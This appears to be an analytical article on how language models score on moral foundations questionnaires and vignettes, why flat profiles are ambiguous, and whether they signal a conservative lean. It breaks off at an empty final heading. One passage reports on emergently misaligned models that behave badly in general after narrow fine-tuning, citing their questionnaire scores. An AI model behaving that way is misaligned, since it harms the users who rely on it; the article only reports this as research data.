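Suppose four respondents fill in the MFQ-30 and each scores 18 on every foundation, an average of 3.0 per item. The table shows each respondent's answers to the 12 care and purity items, in questionnaire order, and the standard deviation of those answers. The answers for the other three foundations follow the same pattern.

| Respondent | Care answers | Purity answers | Standard deviation | Relevance of being good at math | Better to do good than bad |
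|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.00 | 3 | 3 |
| Random | 1, 5, 4, 0, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 5, 5, 0, 2 | 1.87 | 4 | 1 |
| Divided | 1, 5, 5, 1, 5, 1 | 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 5 |
| Moderate | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 0.58 | 0 | 5 |

The constant respondent gives every item the same digit. The random respondent picks digits by chance, so its equal totals are a coincidence. The moderate respondent gives every foundation some weight but none of them a lot.

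The divided respondent has strong views that cancel out when averaged. This person gives great weight to cruelty, harm to animals and care for the weak, but rejects the statement that killing can never be right. On purity, they give great weight to God's approval and chastity but almost none to disgust, so their average of 3.0 reflects neither view. People's answers divide along similar lines, which is why Zakharin and Bates had to split purity into two factors.

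These respondents all have the same five scores of 3.0, so telling them apart requires looking at their individual answers. The constant respondent's answers have a standard deviation of exactly 0. Some models do answer this way. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), five of the 56 models gave the same digit for every item of a 300-item personality questionnaire. But the standard deviation differs little between random answers (1.87) and divided ones (2.00).

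Repeating the questionnaire helps distinguish a divided respondent from a random one, because only the divided respondent gives roughly the same 30 answers again. With a language model, the repeats have to differ in some way, because at temperature 0 even arbitrary answers come back unchanged. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reworded every item without changing its meaning, and had 150 people answer both versions to see how consistent humans are. Consistency alone isn't enough to identify a divided respondent, because a model that always answers 3 is also perfectly consistent, however the items are worded.

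With the stricter rule that Andersen and Dichas use, a respondent who gives every item the same answer fails the two attention checks, but one who answers at random still passes a quarter of the time.

Reversing the response scale is another check. If 0 now means "extremely relevant" and 5 means "not at all relevant", an attentive respondent changes digits and gets the same score after recoding. A respondent who always answers 3 has that answer recoded to 2, so every foundation score drops from 3.0 to 2.0. On the five-point MFQ-2, however, 3 is the middle option in both directions, so the check misses someone who always chooses it. It also misses a respondent who always picks the words "slightly agree", wherever they appear.

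Even together, these checks cannot distinguish the moderate respondent from a model that chooses middling ratings to avoid taking sides. Such a model could read every item, pass both attention checks and still give a middling rating on each moral question.

### Agreement and endorsement

A flat profile with high scores is ambiguous, because the model may endorse every foundation or may tend to agree with whatever it is asked. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 gave strong ratings to all five foundations, which fits either explanation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this tendency to agree in human surveys.

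Psychologists usually use reverse-keyed items, where agreeing lowers the score, to distinguish endorsement from a tendency to agree with any statement. None of the 30 scored items in the MFQ-30 are reverse-keyed. Some relevance items describe good acts, such as caring for someone weak, and others describe bad ones, such as cruelty, but a high rating raises the score in both cases because respondents rate how much the act matters to their judgment.

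Meyer and colleagues use an equation that shows what is lost:

rating = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's real position, and b is a bias toward high or low ratings regardless of the item's content. The keying k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. If k is always +1, the equation reduces to θ + b + error. The questionnaire then measures only the sum of θ and b, and adding more items of the same kind won't separate them.

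Take two respondents who average 4.0 on the care items, ignoring random error. One has a real position of 4.0 and no bias. The other has a neutral position of 2.5 and a bias of 1.5. Their scores on the MFQ-30 are identical. Now add some reverse-keyed items, such as a statement that other people's suffering is not one's problem. The respondent who cares averages 1.0 on these, and the one who agrees with everything averages 4.0. With F as the mean of the ordinary items and R as the mean of the reversed ones:

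θ = m + (F − R) ÷ 2

b = (F + R) ÷ 2 − m

These formulas recover 4.0 and 0 for the respondent who cares, and 2.5 and 1.5 for the other.

Flat profiles would still appear with reverse-keyed items. Someone who agrees with everything would score 2.5 on every foundation after this correction, which is still flat but now looks moderate. Researchers also need to look at F − R, which *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, calls the keying gap. It is zero for a respondent who agrees with every statement and large for one who responds to what the statements say. In that audit the gap was 2.00 for people and 1.51 for GPT-5.4 mini. A neutral respondent also has a keying gap of zero, so researchers need the estimate of b too. If both are zero, the respondent may be neutral or may have chosen the midpoint every time.

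This problem affects flat profiles much more than uneven ones. If the bias adds the same amount to every item, subtracting the respondent's level removes the bias and preserves the differences between foundations. A flat profile has no such differences, only a level, and on the MFQ-30 that level mixes endorsement with bias.

### How much spread comes from noise

Someone who weighs all five foundations equally will rarely get five equal scores. The Norwegian data imply a typical error of about 2.5 points in one person's total for a foundation, or 0.42 on the 0–5 scale. If the five true scores are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.33 times the typical error, which is 5.8 points, or almost 1.0 on the 0–5 scale.

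About one in twenty such people would have a range above 1.6, and about one in twenty would have a range below 0.43. A range of 1.3 in one person is therefore weak evidence of unequal weights, although the same range in the averages of a large group is strong evidence.

A profile can also be too flat. Under the same assumptions, fewer than one evenly balanced person in a thousand would have a range below 0.1. When Andersen and Dichas steered two Qwen3 models by altering their internal activations, the five totals on the 6–36 scale came within 0.13 points of one another, or 0.02 on the scale of a single item. Ordinary human answers would produce a much larger range.

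The human error figure is only a rough guide for models. It relies on Cronbach's alpha, which Jung and colleagues left out of their tests for lack of a suitable sample of respondents. An alternative is to use the model's own answers. If its ratings within a foundation have a standard deviation of s, the average of six has a standard error of s ÷ √6, and the expected range across five foundations with equal true scores is:

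2.33 × s ÷ √6 ≈ 0.95 × s

With six items per foundation, noise alone produces a range across foundation scores about as large as the standard deviation of the individual ratings, so a range of 1 is not unusual if that standard deviation is 1.

Purely random answers have a standard deviation of 1.71, so the foundation scores from a single run should have a range of about 1.6. Such a profile is more uneven than the average profile of American moderates. Random answering gives a flat profile only when repeated runs are averaged, which lowers the expected range to about 0.5 for 10 runs and 0.16 for 100.

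Repeating the questions doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of items, because the six items stay the same. Published error margins may reflect variation between repeats or between items. Costa and colleagues give Claude Haiku 4.5 a fairness score of 3.83 ± 0.17 and describe their margins as standard errors across repeated runs. But this model's answers barely varied between repeats in their main experiment, and rating five items 4 and one item 3 would give the same mean and standard error across items. The margin therefore seems to reflect how much the ratings differ between the fairness items.

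The MFQ-2 is less noisy than the Norwegian MFQ-30 in some countries. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* gives reliabilities from .73 to .95 across nations, using omega, a measure similar to alpha. At these reliabilities, if a person weights all six foundations equally, the expected gap between their highest and lowest scores is 0.6 to 1.3 times the standard deviation of people's scores, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times for the Norwegian MFQ-30.

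No single cutoff for flatness works for every questionnaire and model, but a researcher can compare a profile with shuffled versions of its own ratings. A program shuffles the 30 ratings into five random groups of six, calculates the range of the group averages, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real range is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the answers give no evidence that the model weighs the foundations differently. For the divided respondent, shuffling would typically give a range of about 1.9, so a real range of 0 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. For the constant respondent, every shuffle gives a range of 0, so the test is uninformative.

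## The profiles that language models have produced

Without a persona prompt, language models usually score higher than people do on care and fairness, and about the same or lower on loyalty, authority and purity, so their profiles are more uneven than the average person's. Flat profiles appear in a minority of models and languages, and the same model can have a flat profile in one language and a very uneven one in another.

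### Models tested in 2026

Profiles of the newest models are scarce, partly because some methods don't work on them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models order moral values consistently, using the probabilities that models assign to answers. It leaves out Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. It covers GPT-5.2 and four other models only with their reasoning switched off, because the probabilities can't be extracted after a model has reasoned. First-token scoring has the same limits.

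The questionnaire results from 2026 are mostly uneven. In the Norwegian test by Andersen and Dichas, three of the six models failed the attention check. Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, passed it and scored about 33 out of 36 on both care and fairness, six points above the Norwegian average. Its scores on the three binding foundations were close to average.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives MFQ-2 scores on a recoded scale for base models in three sizes (full, mini and nano). Two of the three models score exactly −0.50 on care with no variation, so the scale probably runs from −0.50 for full endorsement to 0.50 at the opposite end. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six foundation scores is 0.73 for the full model, 0.60 for mini and 0.30 for nano. If the scale does run from −0.50 to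 0.50, these gaps correspond to about 2.9, 2.4 and 1.2 points on the usual 1–5 scale.

The same table includes misaligned versions of these models, which behave badly in general after further training on a narrow topic. The misaligned mini has the flattest profile, with six scores between 0.05 and 0.11, a range of about a quarter of a point on the 1–5 scale. Since these scores are near the middle, they could come from middling ratings on every item or from erratic ratings that average out.

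Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, described two people by one act each and asked models which person was morally better, instead of using rating scales. The 229 acts cover the five foundations and include good deeds as well as wrongs. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each made about 1,700 of these choices. The researchers converted the choices to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each act starts at 1,000 points, gains points when the model judges the person who did it to be better, and loses points when the model prefers the other person.

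The average ratings for each foundation follow a similar pattern across models. Purity acts (called sanctity in this paper and several others) have the lowest average in all ten models, and authority acts have the highest in eight. The gap between the highest and lowest foundation is 35 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, and 61 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Max. These differences are modest, since an act with a 61-point advantage wins about 59% of the time under the usual Elo formula.

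Elo ratings are also hard to interpret as moral weights. Someone who breaks a minor rule will seem better than someone who does something revolting, so authority may rank first because its acts are milder on average. A model that gave purity great weight would rate purity violations harshly, which would lower purity's average. The ratings are also only relative, because one act's gain is another's loss and the overall average stays at 1,000. However, a habit of agreeing or of repeating one digit can't affect them.

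### Fifteen models on the MFQ-30

Costa and colleagues (2025) published scores for all 15 of their models answering without a persona. The table lists the models from the smallest range to the largest. The range and level are calculated from the published scores, and the last row shows the averages for politically moderate Americans.

| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Range | Level |
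|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 0.82 | 3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 2.17 | 3.60 |
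| Llama 4 Scout | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 | 2.55 | 3.51 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 1.83 | 2.59 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.50 | 4.72 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.37 | 3.35 | 3.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.50 | 4.82 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.35 | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.02 | 4.88 | 2.17 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 3.51 | 2.97 |
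| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.57 | 2.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.50 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 3.67 | 2.76 |
| American moderates | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 1.32 | 2.86 |

Thirteen of the 15 models have a range of at least 2 points. This is wider than the range of the average American moderate or liberal profile, the latter being about 1.8 when relevance and agreement scores are combined. The unevenness comes mainly from high scores on care and fairness. The average model scores 0.7 points higher than the moderates on care and 1.0 higher on fairness, but only 0.1 to 0.2 lower on each binding foundation. Gemma 4 shows the same pattern in Norwegian.

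GPT-4.1 Nano has the clearest flat profile. Its level is the second highest in the table, so it rates all the foundations fairly high, with care and fairness only slightly above the rest. If the published margins of error reflect differences between items, a model that weighted the foundations equally would have an expected range of about 0.5. Such a model would show a range at least as large as Nano's 0.82 by chance between 5% and 10% of the time, so there is only weak evidence that Nano weighs the foundations differently.

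Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more doubtful case. Its scores for care, loyalty and authority are all exactly 2.00, with a margin of zero. Taken literally, these scores would mean that it gave every care item a 2, and so rated emotional suffering as only "slightly relevant" to right and wrong.

Another possibility is that Sonnet gave usable ratings for only a few items. Its answers hardly vary between repeats, so an average over six items should usually be a multiple of one sixth, such as 3.83 or 2.17. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores fit this pattern, but Sonnet's are all whole or half numbers. Two items rated 2 and 4 would produce exactly its fairness score of 3.00 ± 1.00, and two rated 2 and 3 would produce its purity score of 2.50 ± 0.50. This is a guess, because Costa and colleagues count each model's failed replies without separating runs with personas from runs without them. It is still a good reason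 not to rely on Sonnet as an example of a flat profile.

### One model, several languages

Aksoy's 2024 MFQ-2 study covers four models that are now old, but it reports separate scores for each language. MistralNeMo's averages across Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi range only from 2.40 for equality to 3.13 for care, but such averages hide much of the variation. The table shows the range across the six foundations in each language, calculated from Aksoy's scores on the 1–5 scale.

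| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | MistralNeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.93 | 2.11 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| French | 2.61 | 1.91 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Spanish | 1.79 | 1.81 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| Russian | 1.85 | 2.36 | 1.84 | 1.46 |
| Chinese | 1.24 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.99 |
| Japanese | 2.06 | 2.11 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| Arabic | 1.10 | 0.46 | 2.39 | 0.72 |
| Farsi | 1.07 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.83 |

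Eight of the 32 profiles have a range below 1.0, a quarter of the scale's width, and five of them are MistralNeMo's. The average profile of American moderates also covers about a quarter of its scale, the MFQ-30. GPT-4o-mini's profile is nearly flat in Arabic and Farsi, but its scores span more than two points in English, Japanese and Russian.

GPT-4o-mini's Arabic profile is flatter than its English one because the high scores fall and the lowest one rises. Care drops from 4.90 to 3.92, while equality rises from 2.79 to 3.46. In Arabic, the model therefore gives similar support to equal incomes and to higher pay for harder work (proportionality is 3.70). The foundation scores vary little between the 100 runs, so chance can't explain the difference between the languages. Translation might explain part of it. Aksoy used the official translations of the questionnaire, but the instructions were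 machine-translated and then checked by native speakers.

These flat profiles also have very different average scores. GPT-4o-mini averages 3.71 in Arabic, Llama 3.1 averages 2.74 in Spanish, and MistralNeMo averages 2.03 in Arabic, about the same as answering "slightly describes me" throughout. Acquiescence raises scores, so it probably doesn't explain MistralNeMo's Arabic profile.

Much of the unevenness in the other profiles comes from equality, which is the lowest score in 25 of the 32 profiles. Care is the highest in 30. On the MFQ-30, by contrast, fairness is the highest score for 12 of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested. The results differ because most MFQ-2 equality items are about everyone having the same income or resources, which models endorse much less than rights and fair treatment. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both studies, scores 4.73 on MFQ-30 fairness and 2.79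 on MFQ-2 equality in English. Without equality, its English range on the MFQ-2 would shrink from 2.11 to 1.55.

A flat profile didn't make a model's answers more like people's in this study. Aksoy compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. MistralNeMo, which had the flattest profile overall, differed significantly from people on all six foundations, while the two GPT models each matched people on two.

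In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) also compared profiles across languages. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to open-weight models and averaged the answers over several wordings of the prompt. They describe the Arabic and Spanish profiles as "comparatively flatter". English and Russian profiles were lower on loyalty and authority, and Hindi profiles were higher on purity.

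That result is provisional. Farid and colleagues say in an appendix note, still there in late September 2026, that the figure and its description come from an earlier set of languages and that they have yet to regenerate the Arabic and Russian results. They report the questionnaire scores only for completeness, because they doubt that a model's direct answers reveal stable values. The Chinese profile is also puzzling because they describe it as high and stable across all five foundations, which sounds just as flat.

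Aksoy's results support the claim only for some models. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini and MistralNeMo have flat profiles, but Llama 3.1 has a range of 2.39. In Spanish, Llama 3.1 has a flat profile, while the other three models have ranges of about 1.8. Averaging over models, as Farid and colleagues did, would hide these differences.

### Ratings of specific acts

The Moral Foundations Vignettes also give uneven profiles, but the order of the foundations changes. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, published by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues in January 2026, reports ratings of 90 vignettes by six chat services: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral. The researchers typed the vignettes into the public chat windows in five random orders and collected 2,700 wrongness ratings from 0 to 4.

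On average, the models rated fairness violations most severely (2.86) and loyalty violations least severely (1.50). All six rated violations of the individualizing foundations more severely than violations of the binding ones. The gap was smallest for Grok 3, at 0.53, and largest for Claude, at 0.93. Claude averaged 2.93 on fairness and 1.19 on loyalty, but Oliver and colleagues list it among the "more balanced models", apparently because its ratings are neither harsh nor lenient overall. They also write in their discussion that liberty received the lowest ratings, although loyalty's were significantly lower in their own statistics.

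Loyalty accounts for much of the gap between the two groups of foundations. On the vignettes, Mistral rated purity violations (2.74) almost as severely as fairness violations (2.75), whereas on the MFQ-30, purity is the lowest score for 11 of the 15 models. The vignettes themselves probably account for some of this difference. One purity vignette describes a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, while a loyalty vignette describes an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. A high purity average may mean only that the purity vignettes describe more shocking acts.

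The models' reasons may not match the intended foundation either. The models justified each rating in one sentence, and Oliver and colleagues used a program to classify these justifications by foundation. In their comparison of the six models, about 82% of the justifications for care and fairness vignettes matched the intended foundation, but only 32% of those for purity vignettes did. If that is right, the models often condemned purity violations for reasons other than purity. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the figure for purity is 93%, and the explanation of the discrepancy is not convincing.

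Some of the ratings were also unstable. Gemini's loyalty ratings hardly agreed from one random order to the next, with an intraclass correlation of .05, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its average loyalty rating of 1.42 is therefore a poor predictor of how it would rate any one loyalty vignette.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared each model's rating with the average rating from a representative sample of Americans to account for the vignettes' uneven severity. He gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Most scores are averages of ten queries. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he instead weighted the three most likely answers by their probabilities but didn't divide by the total of those probabilities, so these scores are slightly too low whenever other answers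 had a meaningful probability.

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The largest difference was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train into their models, but he didn't test this.

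The survey also included acts that break a social norm without being immoral, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most of the models rated these at about 0, and only the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did. Most of the models therefore separated these acts from real violations, which shows that they were responding to the content of the vignettes and not giving every one the same rating.

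Kirgis also checked whether the foundations form the same two groups in models as in people. Ratings for loyalty, authority and purity rose and fell together across models, but ratings for care and fairness did not. Care correlated more closely with authority and purity. Combining care and fairness into one individualizing score may therefore be less justified for models than for people.

For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American ratings. They rated loyalty and authority lower, and care, fairness and liberty higher. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the human ratings, as smaller and earlier models generally did. Kirgis calls these findings preliminary because they depend on a small number of questions and a single human sample.

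### Where flat profiles appear

Few of the tested models had flat profiles in English. On the MFQ-30, two of 15 models have flatter profiles than the average American moderate, and missing answers may explain one of them. On the MFQ-2, MistralNeMo is the only one of Aksoy's four models with an English range below 1.0. None of the six chat services had a flat profile on the vignettes, since even Grok 3's ratings of the individualizing and binding foundations differed by half a point. GPT-3.5 rated all five foundations strongly in 2023, which suggests a flat profile, but a year later GPT-3.5 Turbo had a range of 1.93 in English on the MFQ-2.

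Flat profiles are more common in languages other than English, but the evidence is limited. Seven of the 28 non-English profiles in Aksoy's study have a range below 1.0, and all seven come from three models released in 2024. The 2026 results described here don't include comparable scores in several languages, so newer models may be flat in fewer languages or in different ones.

A model's size is a poor guide to whether its profile will be flat. GPT-4.1 Nano has a much flatter profile than GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1, and among the three base models tested on the MFQ-2 in 2026, the smaller ones are also flatter. But on the MFQ-30, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout all have more uneven profiles than the larger models in their families. These results don't contradict Kirgis, who measured distance from human ratings rather than flatness.

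## Reading a flat profile as a political position

Since American conservatives spread their moral concern more evenly than liberals do, a flat profile can look like a sign of conservatism. The inference has three steps:

1. Human conservatives weigh the five foundations more equally than liberals do.
2. This model weighs the foundations about equally.
3. So this model leans conservative.

The first step has good support in the United States. Combining the relevance and agreement averages from Graham and colleagues gives a range across foundations of 1.79 for liberals and 0.71 for conservatives. Some political scientists think the questionnaire exaggerates this difference, but conservatives would still have the flatter profile if the difference were smaller.

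The second step is weaker because it treats equal scores as equal weights, and a respondent can get equal scores without weighing anything. The third step reverses the original finding. Even if conservatives tend to have flatter profiles, respondents with flat profiles need not tend to be conservative. Suppose 10 models in 100 have conservative values and 4 of those have flat profiles, while 20 of the other 90 have flat profiles because they give every item nearly the same rating. Only 4 of the 24 flat profiles would belong to conservative models. These numbers are invented, and the inference depends on the real ones, which nobody knows.

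### GPT-3 and PaLM in 2023

Abdulhai and colleagues drew a version of this conclusion in 2023 about models that are now long outdated. They gave the MFQ-30 to PaLM and four versions of GPT-3, and compared the scores with the averages for liberals, moderates and conservatives in each of three human samples: anonymous visitors to a research website, American college students and South Korean college students.

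Their measure of distance adds up the absolute differences on the five foundations:

distance = |x₁ − h₁| + |x₂ − h₂| + |x₃ − h₃| + |x₄ − h₄| + |x₅ − h₅|

Here x₁ to x₅ are the model's scores and h₁ to h₅ are the human group's averages. The table shows which political group in each sample is nearest to each model when the model is given no political prompt.

| Model | Anonymous visitors | American students | South Korean students |
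|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Conservative (1.230) | Conservative (2.567) | Conservative (2.567) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Conservative (2.770) | Moderate (2.616) | Moderate (1.817) |
| GPT-3 Curie | Conservative (4.770) | Moderate (3.750) | Conservative (3.500) |
| GPT-3 Babbage | Conservative (3.230) | Conservative (2.600) | Conservative (3.300) |
| PaLM | Moderate (2.750) | Moderate (1.533) | Conservative (0.900) |

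No model was nearest to liberals in any sample. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the training data might have a slight conservative bias, and that training on human feedback might have corrected it in DaVinci3. But for three of the five models, the nearest political group depends on which human sample they are compared with.

DaVinci2 is the clearest case. Its profile was 1.230 away from that of the anonymous conservatives, 1.483 from the moderates' and 4.033 from the liberals'. It also weighted the foundations more evenly by default than when the prompt described it as politically liberal. Abdulhai and colleagues thought this even profile helped explain why the model was closest to conservatives.

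However, the gap between conservatives and moderates is only 0.253 over all five foundations. Changing one item's rating by one point moves a foundation score by 0.167, so one or two such changes could reverse the order. For PaLM, the South Korean conservatives were closer than the moderates by only 0.033.

DaVinci2's default profile is also unlike a conservative's in that its lowest score was for authority. The human conservatives in the 2012 paper scored highest on authority, just ahead of care, when relevance and agreement are combined.

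The political prompts are further evidence that DaVinci2's default profile is not conservative. Telling the model that it was politically conservative increased its distance from the anonymous conservatives from 1.230 to 2.437. In all three samples, the model was closer to human conservatives when told it was politically moderate than when told it was conservative. If the default profile were conservative, the conservative prompt should not have moved the model away from conservatives.

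Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatives, because the conservative prompt lowered its fairness score even though real conservatives value fairness. Human writing could easily contain that caricature. When Graham and colleagues asked people to answer as a typical conservative, the average fairness score was 2.42, while actual conservatives averaged 3.08.

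Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the default profile was stable by putting 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, its care and authority scores changed more, and PaLM's scores were steadier overall. They saw this stability as a sign of a consistent moral bias, but a model whose answers didn't depend on the content of the questions would be just as stable.

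"Moral Foundations of Large Language Models" cautions that conservative-looking scores might not mean a conservative bias in other tasks, and that GPT-3's training data might have included questionnaires completed mostly by conservatives. Even in the paper's own donation experiment, the model with no prompt offered almost as much as it did under the liberal prompt and about four times as much as under the conservative one.

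### A respondent who always gives the same answer

The same distance can be calculated for someone who answers 3 to every item without reading it. Using the combined human averages, the distance from conservatives is:

0.205 + 0.08 + 0.48 + 0.23 + 0.03 = 1.025

and from liberals:

0.765 + 0.77 + 0.775 + 0.585 + 1.02 = 3.915

This respondent is closer to conservatives than DaVinci2 was. The comparison is approximate, because Abdulhai and colleagues say their anonymous group is another sample in the 2009 paper, and those people answered only relevance items. But the relevance averages alone give nearly the same distances, 0.96 from conservatives and 3.41 from liberals. There are no matching figures for moderates. The moderates on the MFQ-30 scoring sheet, who come from another sample, are 2.27 from a respondent who always answers 3.

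The result depends on which number the respondent repeats.

| Answer to every item | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives | Nearer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 15.1 | Liberals |
| 1 | 9.2 | 10.1 | Liberals |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.1 | Liberals |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.0 | Conservatives |
| 4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | Conservatives |
| 5 | 10.8 | 9.9 | Conservatives |

All six profiles are perfectly flat, yet three are nearer to liberals and three to conservatives. The nearer group changes from liberals to conservatives at about 2.3, between the two middle options on the scale. Conservatives are very close to a respondent who always answers 3 because their average level happens to be 3.01 and none of their five averages is more than half a point from it.

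DaVinci2's higher scores on care and fairness suggest that its answers depended at least partly on the questions. But a small distance from conservatives isn't evidence of conservative values if an inattentive respondent gets a smaller one.

### Four models in 2025

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) tested four later models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna. The models answered first with no political instruction, then as a liberal or conservative, and finally as one of 28 invented people, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa.

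Averaged over the four models, the default answers scored higher than those of both human liberals and human conservatives on every foundation. They differed significantly from both groups, and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found no consistent lean in either direction. But the default answers differed little from the models' answers under the conservative prompt, and only the difference on fairness was statistically significant.

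The prompt asked for ratings from 0 to 5, while the paper describes scores from 1 to 6 and doesn't mention any conversion. The published gap can't be the result of comparing human scores from 1 to 6 with model scores from 0 to 5, because it would then put the models' average fairness score at 5.06, above the highest possible rating.

The opposite mistake is harder to exclude. If the researchers added a point to the models' answers but not to the human ones, every default gap would be one point too large, and the models' level would be 2.7 instead of 3.7, below both human groups. In a 2025 study of 15 models by Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini had a level of 3.84 on the 0–5 scale and DeepSeek V3 had 3.60. This makes 3.7 more plausible, so the human and model data were probably on the same scale.

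On that assumption, adding the published gaps to the human averages gives the models' scores. The default scores calculated from the liberals' averages and from the conservatives' averages differ by at most 0.02. One gap, for purity under the conservative prompt, has a minus sign that contradicts the paper's other figures, so it is entered in the table as positive.

| Foundation | Human liberals | Human conservatives | Models, default | Models, liberal prompt | Models, conservative prompt | Models, conservative personas |
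|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.77 | 3.21 | 3.94 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.77 |
| Fairness | 3.77 | 3.08 | 4.05 | 3.86 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Loyalty | 2.23 | 2.52 | 3.18 | 2.42 | 3.32 | 3.65 |
| Authority | 2.42 | 3.23 | 3.71 | 2.13 | 3.67 | 4.61 |
| Purity | 1.98 | 3.03 | 3.68 | 2.01 | 3.52 | 4.41 |
| Level | 2.83 | 3.01 | 3.71 | 2.88 | 3.64 | 3.96 |
| Range | 1.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 1.25 |

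The models score around 4 on care under both the liberal and the conservative prompt, and their fairness scores are nearly as close. Low scores on loyalty, authority and purity distinguish the liberal answers, so anything that raises all the ratings makes the answers look more conservative.

Raising every score by the same amount can change which group a profile is closer to. If one point is added to each of the human liberals' averages, the profile keeps its liberal shape but is closer to human conservatives (a distance of 4.2) than to human liberals (5.0). It is also closer to the models' conservative answers (2.7) than to their liberal ones (4.8).

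In the study by Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini scores far higher on care and fairness than on the binding foundations, which is a liberal pattern. Its profile is nevertheless closer to that of conservatives (a distance of 4.2) than to that of liberals (5.1). After subtracting each profile's overall level, the distances become 3.6 from conservatives and 1.1 from liberals.

With overall levels subtracted, the four-model average default profile is still closer to human conservatives (a distance of 0.6) than to liberals (2.6), so level doesn't fully explain the resemblance. The profile's modest range accounts for some of this, since a perfectly flat profile would also be closer to conservatives (1.0) than to liberals (3.7). The default profile is a little closer to conservatives than a flat one would be, partly because loyalty is the lowest score in both the default and conservative profiles.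 This is some evidence for a conservative pattern, but the average may not describe any of the four models.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the scores may be high because the models tend to agree with rating-scale statements, or because the prompt raised the ratings. They say that separating these two explanations would take further experiments. They don't attribute the high scores to ideology.

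The results with invented personas give another reason to doubt that the default profile is conservative. When given detailed conservative personas, the models rated authority and purity more than a point higher than human conservatives did, and they rated fairness well below its default score. The resulting profile was therefore less even than the default. The default answers resembled "conservative" ones only when the prompt named an ideology without describing a person.

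Simmons (2022) showed that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models reproduce liberal or conservative moral biases when a prompt gives them that political identity. Such results show what a model associates with a political label. Even if its default answers resemble the ones it gives under that label, this doesn't establish that the model holds the views those answers express.

### Evidence for a liberal lean

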